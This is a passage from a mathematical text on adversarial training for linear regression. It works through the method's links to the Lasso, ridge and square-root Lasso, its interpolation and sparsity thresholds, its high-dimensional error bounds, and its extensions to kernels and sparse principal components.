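$$\frac1n X_j^\top(y - X\hat\beta) + \delta\|\hat\beta\|_1\,\frac1n X_j^\top s = \delta\left(\hat m + \delta\|\hat\beta\|_1\right) z_j ,$$

with $z_j$ as in the conditions for the robust target. Without the second term on the left, these would be the conditions of a Lasso with penalty $\delta(\hat m + \delta\|\hat\beta\|_1)$.

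### Why the penalty follows the noise level

The usual Lasso guarantees require λ of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log p/n}$, so the user has to know or estimate σ. In adversarial training, the noise enters through $\hat m$. If the outcome is recorded in grams instead of kilograms, the adversarial objective at 1000β is a million times the old objective at β, so the same δ gives the same model in the new units. The Lasso would need a λ a thousand times as large to do the same.

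In the three-variable example with c = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, the effective penalty on an infinite sample grows with σ: it is 0.086 for σ = 1, 0.166 for σ = 2 and 0.326 for σ = 4. Ribeiro and colleagues use this property to prove a prediction-error bound with δ of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, which does not depend on σ.

The residuals contain both noise and any signal the model has failed to fit, so a large δ increases the penalty further by leaving more signal unfitted. A model with more variables than samples can instead shrink its residuals to zero, which also shrinks the linear term of the penalty. Both effects lead to thresholds.

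### The radius above which every coefficient is zero

Start at β = 0 and take a small step v. To first order the average loss changes by

$$\frac2n\left(\delta\,\|y\|_1\|v\|_* - y^\top X v\right).$$

Among steps with $\|v\|_* = 1$, the largest value of $y^\top Xv$ is $\|X^\top y\|$, measured in the norm of the attack. No step lowers the loss if

$$\delta \ge \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1},$$

and because the loss is convex, zero is then the global minimiser. Below this radius some step does lower the loss. Ribeiro and colleagues prove the same threshold through subgradients.

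For ℓ∞ attacks, the numerator is the largest $|X_j^\top y|$. All the Lasso coefficients become zero when λ reaches this value divided by n, so the adversarial threshold is the Lasso threshold divided by the mean absolute outcome. In the three-variable example with σ = 1 and an infinite sample, the adversarial threshold is 0.72 at c = 0.45 and 0.80 at c = 0.55. At c = 0.55, the model contains only the irrelevant variable x₃ when the attack radius is just below 0.80.

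For ℓ2 attacks without noise, the formula converges to the upper threshold δ₂ of Xing, Zhang and Cheng. Ridge regression has no such threshold because its squared penalty has zero gradient at the origin, so a large penalty shrinks the coefficients without making them zero. The adversarial penalty contains the unsquared norm $\|\beta\|_2$, which is not differentiable at the origin, so a large enough attack can make the coefficients exactly zero.

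### The radius below which training fits the data exactly

When p exceeds n and X has full row rank, many coefficient vectors reproduce every outcome. Take the one with the smallest $\|\beta\|_*$, the minimum-norm interpolator. Its residuals are all zero, and its loss is $\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. Whether a better solution exists depends on how much shorter the vector becomes if it misses some observations slightly. The dual problem

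$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_\alpha\; \alpha^\top y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|X^\top\alpha\| \le 1$$

gives the answer. Its optimal value equals the norm of the interpolator, and $|\hat\alpha_i|$ is the price of observation i: missing it by a small amount e saves at most $|\hat\alpha_i|\,e$ in norm. The miss adds e/n to the mean absolute residual, and the saving is worth $\delta|\hat\alpha_i|\,e$. Missing an observation therefore does not pay if $\delta|\hat\alpha_i| \le 1/n$. The theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues states that the minimum-norm interpolator minimises the adversarial loss if and only if

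$$0 < \delta \le \bar\delta = \frac{1}{n\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty} .$$

As δ increases past $\bar\delta$, the first observation to lose its exact fit is the one with the largest dual variable in absolute value. Ridge regression and the Lasso, by contrast, reach the interpolator only in the limit as λ goes to zero. The difference is visible with a single sample that has y = 1 and an input of Euclidean length one. If a is the coefficient along the input, the square root of the loss under ℓ2 attacks is $|1 - a| + \delta|a|$, which has its minimum at a = 1 for δ < 1 and at a = 0 for δ > 1. Adversarial training therefore jumps from a perfect fit to predicting zero as δ passes 1, whereas the ridge coefficient shrinks continuously from 1 toward 0 as λ grows.

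The threshold can be far below the smallest nonzero entry of X, which *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) had earlier given, incorrectly, as a radius below which training always interpolates. Suppose two nearly identical inputs, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1.01, 1), have outcomes 1 and −1. Every interpolator needs a coefficient of −200 on the second variable, and its absolute coefficients sum to at least 401. At δ = 0.5, half the smallest entry, interpolating therefore gives an adversarial loss of at least about 40,000, against 1 for predicting zero. The dual solution is (201, −200), so $\bar\delta$ under ℓ∞ attacks is 1/402, or about 0.0025. From δ = 0.005 upward, the trained coefficients are all zero.

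Bounds on $\bar\delta$ that don't require solving the dual problem are loose. For ℓ∞ attacks, Ribeiro and colleagues show that $n\bar\delta$ lies between $\sigma_{\min}(X)/\sqrt p$ and $\sqrt p\,\sigma_{\max}(X)$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values. For independent standard Gaussian inputs with n = 60 and p = 200, this puts $\bar\delta$ between about 0.008 and 5.

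Interpolating the training data does not necessarily make a linear model fragile. The attack raises the root-mean-square error of any linear model by at most $\delta\|\hat\beta\|_*$, and the minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest $\|\hat\beta\|_*$ of all models that fit the data exactly, provided the norm it minimises is the dual of the attack norm. If the model minimises the ℓ2 norm and the attack is ℓ∞, the guarantee worsens by a factor of up to $\sqrt p$.

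A radius below $\bar\delta$ is a poor choice for recovering β\* when the data are noisy. An interpolator fits the noise as well as the signal, so the mean squared distance between its predictions and the true values $X\beta^*$ is about σ², however large n is. Ribeiro and colleagues deduce from this that the radius in their error bound must exceed $\bar\delta$ once n is large, if the noise is Gaussian and the inputs are bounded.

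### When the path matches ridge or the Lasso

Between the two thresholds, the solution coincides with a Lasso or ridge solution if the residual signs satisfy $X^\top s = 0$ and no residual is zero. Ribeiro and colleagues show that it then also minimises

$$\frac1n\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \left(\delta\|\beta\|_* + \frac1n s^\top y\right)^2 .$$

When s is fixed at its value for the solution, the penalty depends on β only through its norm. The solution therefore lies on the Lasso path for ℓ∞ attacks and on the ridge path for ℓ2 attacks, although there is no closed-form formula for λ in terms of δ.

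An easier condition to check is that all outcomes are positive, every variable has sample mean zero, and $\|\hat\beta\|_*$ is at most the smallest ratio $|y_i|/\|x_i\|$. No prediction then exceeds its outcome. Apart from ties, every residual is therefore positive, so $s$ consists of ones, and $X^\top s = 0$ because the variables are centred.

This regression is unusual because the variables have mean zero, the outcome does not, and the model has no intercept. The residuals therefore contain the whole mean outcome, $\bar y$. The matching Lasso penalty is $\delta(\bar y + \delta\|\hat\beta\|_1)$, which barely depends on the noise. The match with the Lasso is exact here only because the penalty no longer scales with the noise.

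Ribeiro and colleagues argue more generally that, for inputs with a distribution symmetric about zero, the match should hold approximately in large samples because $X^\top s/n$ tends to zero by the law of large numbers. But this treats the signs as unrelated to the inputs, and a penalised fit leaves residuals that correlate with the variables. In the Gaussian model, $X^\top s/n$ converges to $\gamma\Sigma(\beta^* - \beta)/\tau$ at any fixed β, which is zero only if β = β\*. The Lasso form still holds in that model because this limit is proportional to the covariance between the inputs and the residuals, so the two terms on the left of the optimality conditions merge into one. For symmetric inputs that are not Gaussian, the resemblance is an empirical regularity, which Ribeiro and colleagues also see in data on diabetes patients.

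### Perturbing columns or distributions instead of samples

Adversarial training limits the perturbation of each sample, which is a row of X. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) limits the perturbation of each column instead. The adversary can add any vector of Euclidean length at most $\delta\sqrt n$ to each column, and the learner minimises the largest possible length of the residual vector. By the triangle inequality, the attack can lengthen that vector by at most $\delta\sqrt n\,\|\beta\|_1$. The adversary reaches this bound by aligning every column's perturbation with the residual vector and choosing each sign so that the residual grows. Dividing the largest length by $\sqrt n$ gives the square-root Lasso objective, $\hat\tau + \delta\|\beta\|_1$, where $\hat\tau$ is the root-mean-square residual on the unperturbed data.

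The column limits permit every ℓ∞ attack of radius δ, because a column of n entries, each at most δ in absolute value, has a Euclidean length of at most $\delta\sqrt n$. They also permit attacks that move some samples further than others, which accounts for the difference between $\hat\tau$ and $\hat m$. The worst attack moves sample i by $\delta|r_i|/\hat\tau$ in every coordinate where β is nonzero, so the samples with the worst fit move furthest.

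Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, arrive at the square-root Lasso from a third direction, called distributionally robust optimisation. Their adversary replaces the empirical distribution of the data by a nearby one. Nearness is a transport cost, namely the average squared distance over which the adversary moves the data points. If the adversary may move inputs but not outcomes, measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm and has a total budget of δ², the worst expected squared error is $(\hat\tau + \delta\|\beta\|_1)^2$. To see why, let sample i move by $d_i$. The average loss is then

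$$\hat\tau^2 + 2\|\beta\|_1\,\frac1n\sum_i |r_i|\,d_i + \|\beta\|_1^2\,\frac1n\sum_i d_i^2 ,$$

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the middle sum is largest when $d_i$ is proportional to $|r_i|$. This is the same uneven attack as in the column version.

The table lists the perturbation sets together because they are easy to confuse. The last row comes from El Ghaoui and Lebret. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) presents their result alongside that of Xu and colleagues.

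| What the adversary may do | Objective | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Move each sample by at most δ in ℓ∞ norm | $\frac1n\sum_i(\lvert r_i\rvert + \delta\|\beta\|_1)^2$ | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
| Change each column by at most $\delta\sqrt n$ in Euclidean length | $\hat\tau + \delta\|\beta\|_1$ | Square-root Lasso |
| Move samples with mean squared ℓ∞ distance at most δ², outcomes fixed | $(\hat\tau + \delta\|\beta\|_1)^2$ | Square-root Lasso |
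| Change the whole matrix by at most $\delta\sqrt n$ in Euclidean length | $\hat\tau + \delta\|\beta\|_2$ | Ridge, with a penalty that depends on the fit |

The ordinary Lasso does not have its own row. For a given $\lambda$, it solves the column problem at radius $\lambda/\hat\tau$. Because $\hat\tau$ comes from the Lasso solution, we know which perturbations the Lasso guards against only after fitting it.

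### Kernels

The identity requires the prediction to be linear in whatever the adversary perturbs. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) applies the identity to nonlinear regression. A kernel method maps each input x to a feature vector φ(x), which may be infinite-dimensional, and predicts with a function f that is linear in φ(x). If the adversary perturbs φ(x) rather than x, by at most δ in the norm of the feature space, the largest squared error is $(|y - f(x)| + \delta\|f\|)^2$, where ‖f‖ is the norm of f in that space.

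Real attacks change x, but this loss is an upper bound on the loss under any change to x that moves φ(x) by at most δ. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-a\|x - x'\|_2^2}$, the squared distance between the features of x and x + Δ is $2 - 2e^{-a\|\Delta\|_2^2}$. With a = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound therefore covers input shifts of Euclidean length up to about 0.07. The paper's table has δ where this calculation gives δ², so it overstates the protected radius when δ is below one.

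The training algorithm repeatedly fits a weighted kernel ridge regression, giving sample $i$, with residual $r_i$, a weight proportional to $(|r_i| + \delta\|f\|)/|r_i|$. Samples that the model already fits well gain weight, so training can drive residuals all the way to zero.

The noise scaling also carries over. Let R be the norm of the true function. With δ of order $1/\sqrt n$, the paper bounds the mean squared error at the training inputs by a multiple of $\sigma R/\sqrt n$, up to smaller terms. Kernel ridge regression has a bound of the same order if its penalty is proportional to σ/R. If the penalty is set without knowing σ/R, the bound is of order $(\sigma^2 + R^2)/\sqrt n$, which is about ten times as large when σ = 0.1R. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ by less.

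A single kernel gives a ridge-like penalty, which does not select variables. The paper also considers a sum of functions $f_j$, each with its own kernel, and an adversary who may perturb each feature vector separately by δ. The penalty then becomes $\delta\sum_j\|f_j\|$, which can remove whole functions from the model. With one linear kernel per variable, it reduces to $\delta\|\beta\|_1$, so ℓ∞ adversarial training is a special case.

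### Why an equivalence proves no consistency

These identities hold for any X and y, even if no linear model generated the data. They don't involve β\* or S, so they cannot by themselves show that an estimate converges to either. For example, at c = 0.55 the square-root Lasso solves its robust regression problem exactly at every radius, but on an infinite sample it never selects the right variables.

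*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes the Lasso's sparsity as a consequence of robustness, in which the best strategy is to rely on the most stable variables. This idea rests on a theorem by Xu and colleagues that a variable gets a zero coefficient if some permitted perturbation makes it irrelevant. For squared error, they derive a geometric condition that excludes a variable if its projection onto the span of y and the relevant variables is no longer than the permitted perturbation.

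This condition is nearly useless in the three-variable example. At c = 0.45 and σ = 1, it excludes x₃ only when δ is at least 0.64, but the square-root Lasso already sets every coefficient to zero at δ = 0.58. The irrepresentable condition shows that x₃ is excluded at every radius. Robustness explains why some coefficients are zero, but it is of little help in predicting which ones.

Xu and colleagues prove a form of consistency from robustness under additional assumptions. They keep p fixed, assume that the data have a density with bounded support, and let δ shrink slowly enough that $n\delta^{p+1}$ still goes to infinity. The perturbation set then contains a smoothed version of the sample that converges to the true distribution, and the prediction error converges to the best achievable by a linear model. The theorem does not cover recovery of the nonzero coefficients. The radius δ is also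 far too large for high dimensions. With p = 10 and a million samples, $n^{-1/(p+1)}$ is about 0.28, whereas $\sqrt{\log p/n}$ is 0.0015.

Blanchet and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that the perturbation set contain some distribution for which β\* is the least-squares solution, which need not be the true distribution. Under their conditions, the smallest radius that achieves this with a chosen probability is of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$. Calculating this radius uses the distribution of the noise, which the equivalence does not.

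For adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues leave selection consistency to future work. A proof cannot simply cite the Lasso's, because an irrelevant variable stays out only if

$$\left|\frac1n X_j^\top(y - X\hat\beta) + \delta\|\hat\beta\|_1\,\frac1n X_j^\top s\right| \le \delta\left(\hat m + \delta\|\hat\beta\|_1\right).$$

The Lasso argument controls the first term. The second term depends on the signs of all n residuals, and the right side is random and depends on the solution.

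## Finite-sample error bounds: when the estimate converges

Adversarial training converges to the robust target when the number of variables p is small relative to the number of samples n. Xing, Song and Cheng prove this for Gaussian inputs, ℓ2 attacks and a fixed radius δ, provided that p grows more slowly than $\sqrt n/\log n$. Sparse regression usually has p much larger than n. In that setting, training under ℓ2 attacks can end up no better than predicting zero for every input, while training under ℓ∞ attacks can come close to the best possible error rate if δ shrinks with n at the right speed.

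### Why ℓ2 adversarial training fails when p is much larger than n

Let $\sigma_y^2 = \beta^{*\top}\Sigma\beta^* + \sigma^2$ be the variance of the outcome. A model that predicts zero has an adversarial loss of exactly $\sigma_y^2$, because it has no coefficients for the adversary to exploit. Xing, Song and Cheng run gradient descent on the adversarial loss from β = 0 and stop when the root-mean-square residual falls below $\sigma_y/\sqrt{\log n}$. If $(\log n)\sqrt{n/p}$ goes to zero, the training loss becomes a vanishing fraction of $\sigma_y^2$, while the population loss under attack converges to $\sigma_y^2$ itself. (They smooth the attack slightly so that the loss has a gradient everywhere, but the result holds however small the smoothing.)

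The reason is that a very short coefficient vector can fit the training data. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance. Each $x_i$ then has a squared length of about p, and two different inputs are nearly orthogonal. The vector

$$\hat\beta \approx \frac1p\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

therefore reproduces every outcome approximately, since $x_i^\top\hat\beta \approx y_i\|x_i\|_2^2/p \approx y_i$. Its squared length is only about $\sigma_y^2\,n/p$. An ℓ2 attack changes a prediction by at most $\delta\|\hat\beta\|_2$, which goes to zero for any fixed δ, so the training loss vanishes even under attack. But a new input is nearly orthogonal to all the training inputs. The model predicts almost zero for it and misses the whole outcome.

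The simulation in the paper uses n = 20, p = 1,000, ten true coefficients equal to one and σ = 1. The training loss falls to about zero for δ = 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and the three training curves coincide, while the test loss settles at a positive constant. The formulas for uncorrelated inputs indicate that this constant is high. At δ = 0.1, they give the minimum-norm interpolator an adversarial risk of about 11.1, compared with 11 for predicting zero and 1.6 for the robust target.

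Gradient descent behaves this way because the attack barely affects its path. In the proof, the attack changes each gradient by a relative amount of order $\sqrt{n\log n/p}$, so adversarial training moves towards the same interpolator as ordinary least squares. The interpolation threshold $\bar\delta$ supports the same conclusion. For uncorrelated inputs under ℓ2 attacks, it is roughly $\sqrt{p/(2n\log n)}$, which is about 3 in the simulation and grows without limit as p/n does, so it eventually exceeds any fixed attack radius.

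A larger radius would not help. A component of β that is orthogonal to all the training inputs leaves the residuals unchanged and only lengthens β, so the ℓ2 solution always lies in the span of the n inputs. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, that span captures on average only a fraction n/p of the squared length of β\*. The squared error $\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_2^2$ is therefore at least about $(1 - n/p)\|\beta^*\|_2^2$ at every δ. The training objective needs another assumption, and the natural one is sparsity.

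### Adding a Lasso penalty

Xing, Song and Cheng add $\lambda\|\beta\|_1$ to the ℓ2 adversarial loss. The interpolator has a tiny ℓ2 norm, but it spreads its weight over all p variables, so its ℓ1 norm is about $0.8\,\sigma_y\sqrt n$. If λ is at least $c\,\sigma_y\sqrt{s\log p/n}$, the penalty on the interpolator is at least about $0.8c\,\sigma_y^2\sqrt{s\log p}$. For large c, this penalty exceeds the loss of predicting zero, so the interpolator can no longer be the solution.

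Their theorem has the following assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance, and β\* is sparse.
- The radius satisfies $\delta < \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\|\beta^*\|_2/\sigma_y$, which ensures that the robust target is not zero.
- The penalty is at least $c\,\sigma_y\sqrt{s\log p/n}$ for a large constant c, and $\lambda/\sigma_y$ still goes to zero.
- The smoothing of the attack vanishes relative to $\sigma_y^2$ and is small compared with the penalty.

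Under these assumptions, the adversarial risk converges to its minimum, relative to $\sigma_y^2$, and the paper gives an error $\|\hat\beta - \beta_\delta\|_1$ of order λ.

The target here is $\beta_\delta$, not β\*. With identity covariance, this robust target is a shrunken copy of β\* with the same support, but the theorem does not show that the estimate has that support. Identity covariance simplifies the proof and also supports the use of a penalty that favours sparse solutions, which is no longer justified when correlations make the ℓ2 target dense.

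The stated order of the error also needs a qualification. Write $v = \hat\beta - \beta_\delta$. The proof in the appendix ends with an inequality of the form

$$\delta^2\left(1 - \frac2\pi\right)\frac{\|v_S\|_1^2}{s} \;\le\; C\lambda\,\|v_S\|_1 ,$$

which gives an absolute error of order $s\lambda/\delta^2$. This is of order λ only if s stays bounded. With the smallest permitted λ, the bound grows like $s^{3/2}\sqrt{\log p/n}$, whereas the classical Lasso bound grows like $s\sqrt{\log p/n}$. The extra $\sqrt s$ comes from the condition on λ and looks avoidable. It bounds the largest of p averages of n independent terms each, and such a maximum is normally of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$.

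The factor $1/\delta^2$ would make the bound useless for weak attacks, although the ordinary Lasso, with δ = 0, works well. It comes from a wasteful step. Up to sampling error, the proof bounds the curvature of the loss from below by

$$(1 - 2\gamma\delta + \delta^2)\,\|v\|_2^2, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{2/\pi},$$

and then keeps only $\delta^2(1-\gamma^2)\|v\|_2^2$. But the expression in brackets equals $(\delta-\gamma)^2 + 1 - \gamma^2$, which is at least 0.36 for every δ. Using this instead gives an error of order sλ, with no blow-up at small radii.

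### ℓ∞ adversarial training without an added penalty

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the worst-case loss already contains $\|\beta\|_1$, so a separate Lasso penalty may be unnecessary. The available bounds compare the estimate with β\* through the error at the training inputs, $\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^*)\|_2^2/n$, and let the attack radius δ shrink as n grows. The ℓ2 theorem instead keeps the radius fixed and compares the estimate with the robust target.

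Let $m = \|w\|_1/n$ be the mean absolute noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if $\delta \ge 3\|X^\top w\|_\infty/\|w\|_1$, then

$$\frac1n\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^*)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 8\delta\|\beta^*\|_1\left(m + 10\,\delta\|\beta^*\|_1\right).$$

The bound holds without a restricted eigenvalue condition, even if $\beta^*$ is not sparse. When $\delta$ is of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, the leading term is of order $\sigma\|\beta^*\|_1\sqrt{\log p/n}$, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many samples. The Lasso has the same slow rate without assumptions on the design.

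Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, obtain a faster rate by adding sparsity and a restricted eigenvalue condition. Let κ be the restricted eigenvalue. (Their version of the condition is slightly stronger than the one introduced earlier, because the denominator contains all of v instead of only its part on J.) If $\delta \ge 2\|X^\top w\|_\infty/\|w\|_1$, they show that

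$$\frac{1}{n}\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^*)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 6\,\delta^2 s\,\max\left\{\frac{9m^2}{\kappa^2},\; 164\,\|\beta^*\|_2^2\right\}.$$

With δ of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, this bound is of order $s\log p/n$ if σ and $\|\beta^*\|_2$ stay bounded and κ stays away from zero. No estimator can improve on this rate over all s-sparse vectors by more than a logarithmic factor. Xie and Huo describe their result as the first proof that adversarial training achieves this rate.

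The requirement that $\|\beta^*\|_2$ stay bounded matters because, if every relevant variable has a coefficient of one, then $\|\beta^*\|_2^2 = s$ and the error bound grows like $s^2\log p/n$.

### How the proof works

The proof starts as the Lasso proof did, by comparing the training objective at $\hat\beta$ and at β\*. With $v = \hat\beta - \beta^*$, this gives

$$\frac{1}{2n}\|Xv\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac1n w^\top Xv + \delta m\left(\|\beta^*\|_1 - \|\hat\beta\|_1\right) + \frac{\delta}{n}\|Xv\|_1\|\hat\beta\|_1 + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\left(\|\beta^*\|_1^2 - \|\hat\beta\|_1^2\right).$$

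The first two terms on the right are those of a Lasso with penalty δm. As in the Lasso proof, the condition on δ makes this penalty at least twice the largest sample covariance between the noise and any variable, so the noise term is at most $\tfrac{\delta m}{2}\|v\|_1$.

The third term is new. In adversarial training, the strength of the penalty depends on the residuals, which change when $\hat\beta$ moves away from $\beta^*$. To control this term, Xie and Huo first use the optimality conditions to show that $\|\hat\beta\|_1 \le 9\|\beta^*\|_1$. They then consider two cases.

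If $\|v\|_1 \le 2(\|\hat\beta\|_1 - \|\beta^*\|_1)$, the penalty outweighs the noise, and only the third term remains. The root-mean-square prediction error is then at most $2\delta\|\hat\beta\|_1$, and hence at most $18\delta\|\beta^*\|_1$. Since $\beta^*$ has $s$ nonzero entries, $\|\beta^*\|_1^2 \le s\|\beta^*\|_2^2$, which gives the second entry in the maximum.

Otherwise v satisfies $\|v_{S^c}\|_1 \le 3\|v_S\|_1$, so the error is nearly sparse and the restricted eigenvalue condition applies. The condition bounds $\|v_S\|_1$ by $\sqrt s\,\|Xv\|_2/(\kappa\sqrt n)$. This leaves a quadratic inequality in the prediction error, and solving it gives the stated bound.

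This division also shows why a bound on prediction error does not immediately give a bound on estimation error. The restricted eigenvalue condition bounds $\|v\|_2$ as well in the second case, but it does not apply in the first because $v$ need not be nearly sparse. Xie and Huo leave estimation error and variable selection to future work.

### Choosing the radius

The condition on δ involves the unobserved noise, but its scale cancels. With probability at least 1 − 2/p, the largest $|X_j^\top w|/n$ is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\log p/n}$, provided that each variable has mean square at most one. The mean absolute noise is close to 0.80σ and, except with a probability that is exponentially small in n, at least 0.70σ. Twice the ratio of these two bounds is

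$$\delta = \frac{4}{\sqrt{2/\pi} - 1/10}\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}} \approx 5.7\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}},$$

which does not depend on σ.

This formula is a guide to the rate, but it can give too large a radius in practice. With p = 1,000, n = 500, uncorrelated inputs, ten true coefficients equal to one and σ = 1, it gives δ ≈ 0.67. On an infinite sample, every coefficient is zero once the radius exceeds about 0.38, and the threshold is only a little higher at n = 500, so training at the prescribed radius would set every coefficient to zero. Xie and Huo use $1/\sqrt n$ instead in their simulations, which would be 0.045 here.

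The constants in the bound are also very large. With uncorrelated inputs, s = 10 and p = 10 million, the guaranteed error at the prescribed radius falls below that of predicting zero only when n exceeds about 5.2 million.

Much of this comes from the term in $\|\beta^*\|_2^2$, which does not disappear even when there is no noise. The population formulas suggest that it is a by-product of the proof. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, the ℓ∞ target shrinks each relevant coefficient by at most $\lambda_\delta$, and $\lambda_\delta$ is at most 1.25δτ, where τ is the standard deviation of the residual. The squared error of the target is therefore at most $\tfrac{\pi}{2}s\delta^2\tau^2$. Substituting $\tau^2 = \sigma^2 + \|\beta_\delta - \beta^*\|_2^2$ gives

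$$\|\beta_\delta-\beta^*\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{\tfrac{\pi}{2}s\delta^2\sigma^2}{1 - \tfrac{\pi}{2}s\delta^2}$$

whenever the denominator is positive. This bound scales with the noise variance, as the Lasso's does, and does not involve the size of β\*. A finite-sample proof with the same property would be a real improvement.

### Perturbing variables in groups

Relevant variables often come in groups, such as the genes of one pathway or the dummy variables that encode one categorical factor. Xie and Huo also analyse an adversary who may shift each group of inputs by a limited Euclidean length. If the limit for group l is $\delta_l$, the worst-case error of a sample is

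$$|y - x^\top\beta| + \sum_{l=1}^L \delta_l\,\|\beta_l\|_2 ,$$

where $\beta_l$ contains the coefficients of group l and L is the number of groups. The penalty is that of the group Lasso, which keeps or drops whole groups.

If the relevant variables lie in g groups that contain k variables in total, the prediction error is of order $(k + g\log L)/n$, again for bounded σ and $\|\beta^*\|_2$. The theorem takes $\delta_l$ of order $\sqrt{(p_l + \log L)/n}$ for a group of $p_l$ variables. It also assumes a group version of the restricted eigenvalue condition and that the variables within each group are uncorrelated in the sample.

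The group bound can be lower than the ordinary one because it has a logarithmic term for each relevant group instead of each relevant variable. With 1,000 variables in 100 groups of ten, and 50 relevant variables that fill five groups, $s\log p$ is 345 and $k + g\log L$ is 73. The published constants, 432 for the group bound and 192 for the ordinary bound, reduce this advantage to a factor of about 2.1. If the 50 relevant variables are instead spread over 50 groups, $k$ is 500 and the group bound is nearly five times the ordinary one. Both are upper bounds, so comparing them does not show which method has the smaller error on a given problem.

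### The same attack at two radii

The success at $\delta \approx \sqrt{\log p/n}$ seems to conflict with another claim by Xing, Song and Cheng. They state that when p/n diverges and δ is of order $1/\sqrt p$, ℓ∞ adversarial training fails in the same way as ℓ2 training, with the training loss going to zero while the population loss goes to $\sigma_y^2$.

Part of the answer is that the radii differ greatly. With n = 10,000 and p = 1 million, $1/\sqrt p$ is 0.001 and $\sqrt{\log p/n}$ is 0.037, before multiplying by any constant. The two radii also lie on opposite sides of the interpolation threshold $\bar\delta$. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, a rough calculation puts $\bar\delta$ near $\sqrt{\log p/(n\log n)}$, or about 0.01 here, so the smaller radius leads to an exact fit. The larger radius lies above the threshold when its constant and n are large enough, because an interpolator's error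 at the training inputs does not go to zero.

But an exact fit under ℓ∞ attacks is not necessarily as bad as the claim suggests. Below $\bar\delta$ the exact solution is the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm, and it is very different from the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Guillaume Wang, Konstantin Donhauser and Fanny Yang proved in 2022 that, with noisy outcomes, uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and a sparse β\*, the squared error of the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator on new inputs is of order

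$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\log(p/n)} .$$

This goes to zero as p/n diverges, if p does not grow too fast with n. The interpolator recovers most of the signal and fits the noise with small coefficients on many irrelevant variables. With more such variables per sample, more of them match the noise by chance, and the fit does less harm elsewhere. At $\delta = 1/\sqrt p$ the attack also adds little to the loss, because the absolute coefficients sum to much less than $\sqrt p$. For a sparse β\*, the population loss of the exact solution therefore converges to σ², not to $\sigma_y^2$.

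The claim of failure does hold for the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator, which gradient descent from zero approaches first. Its ℓ1 norm is about $0.8\sigma_y\sqrt n$, so at $\delta = 1/\sqrt p$ its training loss is about $0.64\,\sigma_y^2\,n/p$. The minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator has an even lower loss, but both losses are close to zero, so an algorithm that stops when the loss is negligible can stop at the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator instead.

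The minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator is consistent, but its error falls very slowly as p/n grows and rises with n at a fixed p. For p = 1 million and s = 10, raising n from 1,000 to 10,000 increases $1/\log(p/n)$ from 0.14 to 0.22, whereas $s\log p/n$ falls from 0.14 to 0.014. A radius of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$ is therefore the better choice for estimating β\* from noisy data, though the right constant is probably well below 5.7.

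### Sparse principal components under attack

Principal component analysis summarises many variables by the few directions in which they vary most. Each direction normally has weight on every variable, which makes it hard to interpret and unreliable when p exceeds n. Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, obtain sparse directions by letting an adversary perturb the compressed data. For a fixed direction α of unit length, the method chooses weights β by minimising

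$$\frac1n\sum_i\left(\delta\|\beta\|_1 + |x_i^\top(\alpha-\beta)|\right)^2 .$$

This is ℓ∞ adversarial regression with $\alpha^\top x_i$ in place of the outcome. The algorithm starts α at the ordinary principal component and then alternates between updating β and α.

The error bound assumes that the inputs have unit variance in all directions except a few, in which the variance is larger. Let β\* be one of these directions, let $v = \hat\beta - \beta^*$, and let a be the mean of $|x_i^\top(\alpha-\beta^*)|$ over the sample. For any fixed α,

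$$v^\top\Sigma v \;\le\; v^\top(\Sigma-\hat\Sigma)v + 4(\alpha-\beta^*)^\top\hat\Sigma v + 4\delta a\left(\|\beta^*\|_1-\|\hat\beta\|_1\right) + 2\delta^2\left(\|\beta^*\|_1^2+\|\hat\beta\|_1^2\right).$$

If δ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and $\|\hat\beta\|_1$ stays bounded, all terms on the right except the second vanish as n grows. Vävinggren and colleagues describe the second term as a constant error floor.

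The regression bounds have no such floor. Their corresponding term contains $X^\top w/n$, which averages out because the noise is independent of the inputs. Here, the available outcome, $\alpha^\top x_i$, differs from the desired one, $\beta^{*\top}x_i$, by a linear function of the inputs. The sample covariance between this difference and the inputs converges to $\Sigma(\alpha-\beta^*)$, which is zero only if α is already correct. More samples therefore reduce the sampling error but not the error from α. The first α comes from the ordinary principal component, which is inconsistent when p grows in proportion to n.

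The error may still fall below this floor, because the inequality is only an upper bound. The inequality also does not yet give a convergence rate, since v appears on both sides. A rate would require proving that the alternating updates bring α closer to β\*, and the problem is not jointly convex in α and β.

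## Selection proofs for adversarial training on clean data

An estimator can have a small prediction error without correctly identifying which coefficients are zero. The published results on exact zeros for ℓ∞ adversarial training on clean inputs assume a fixed number of variables. In high dimensions, there is a selection theorem for the related problem of finding which variables are directly linked to one another, but apparently none for ordinary regression.

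### The limiting distribution for a fixed number of variables

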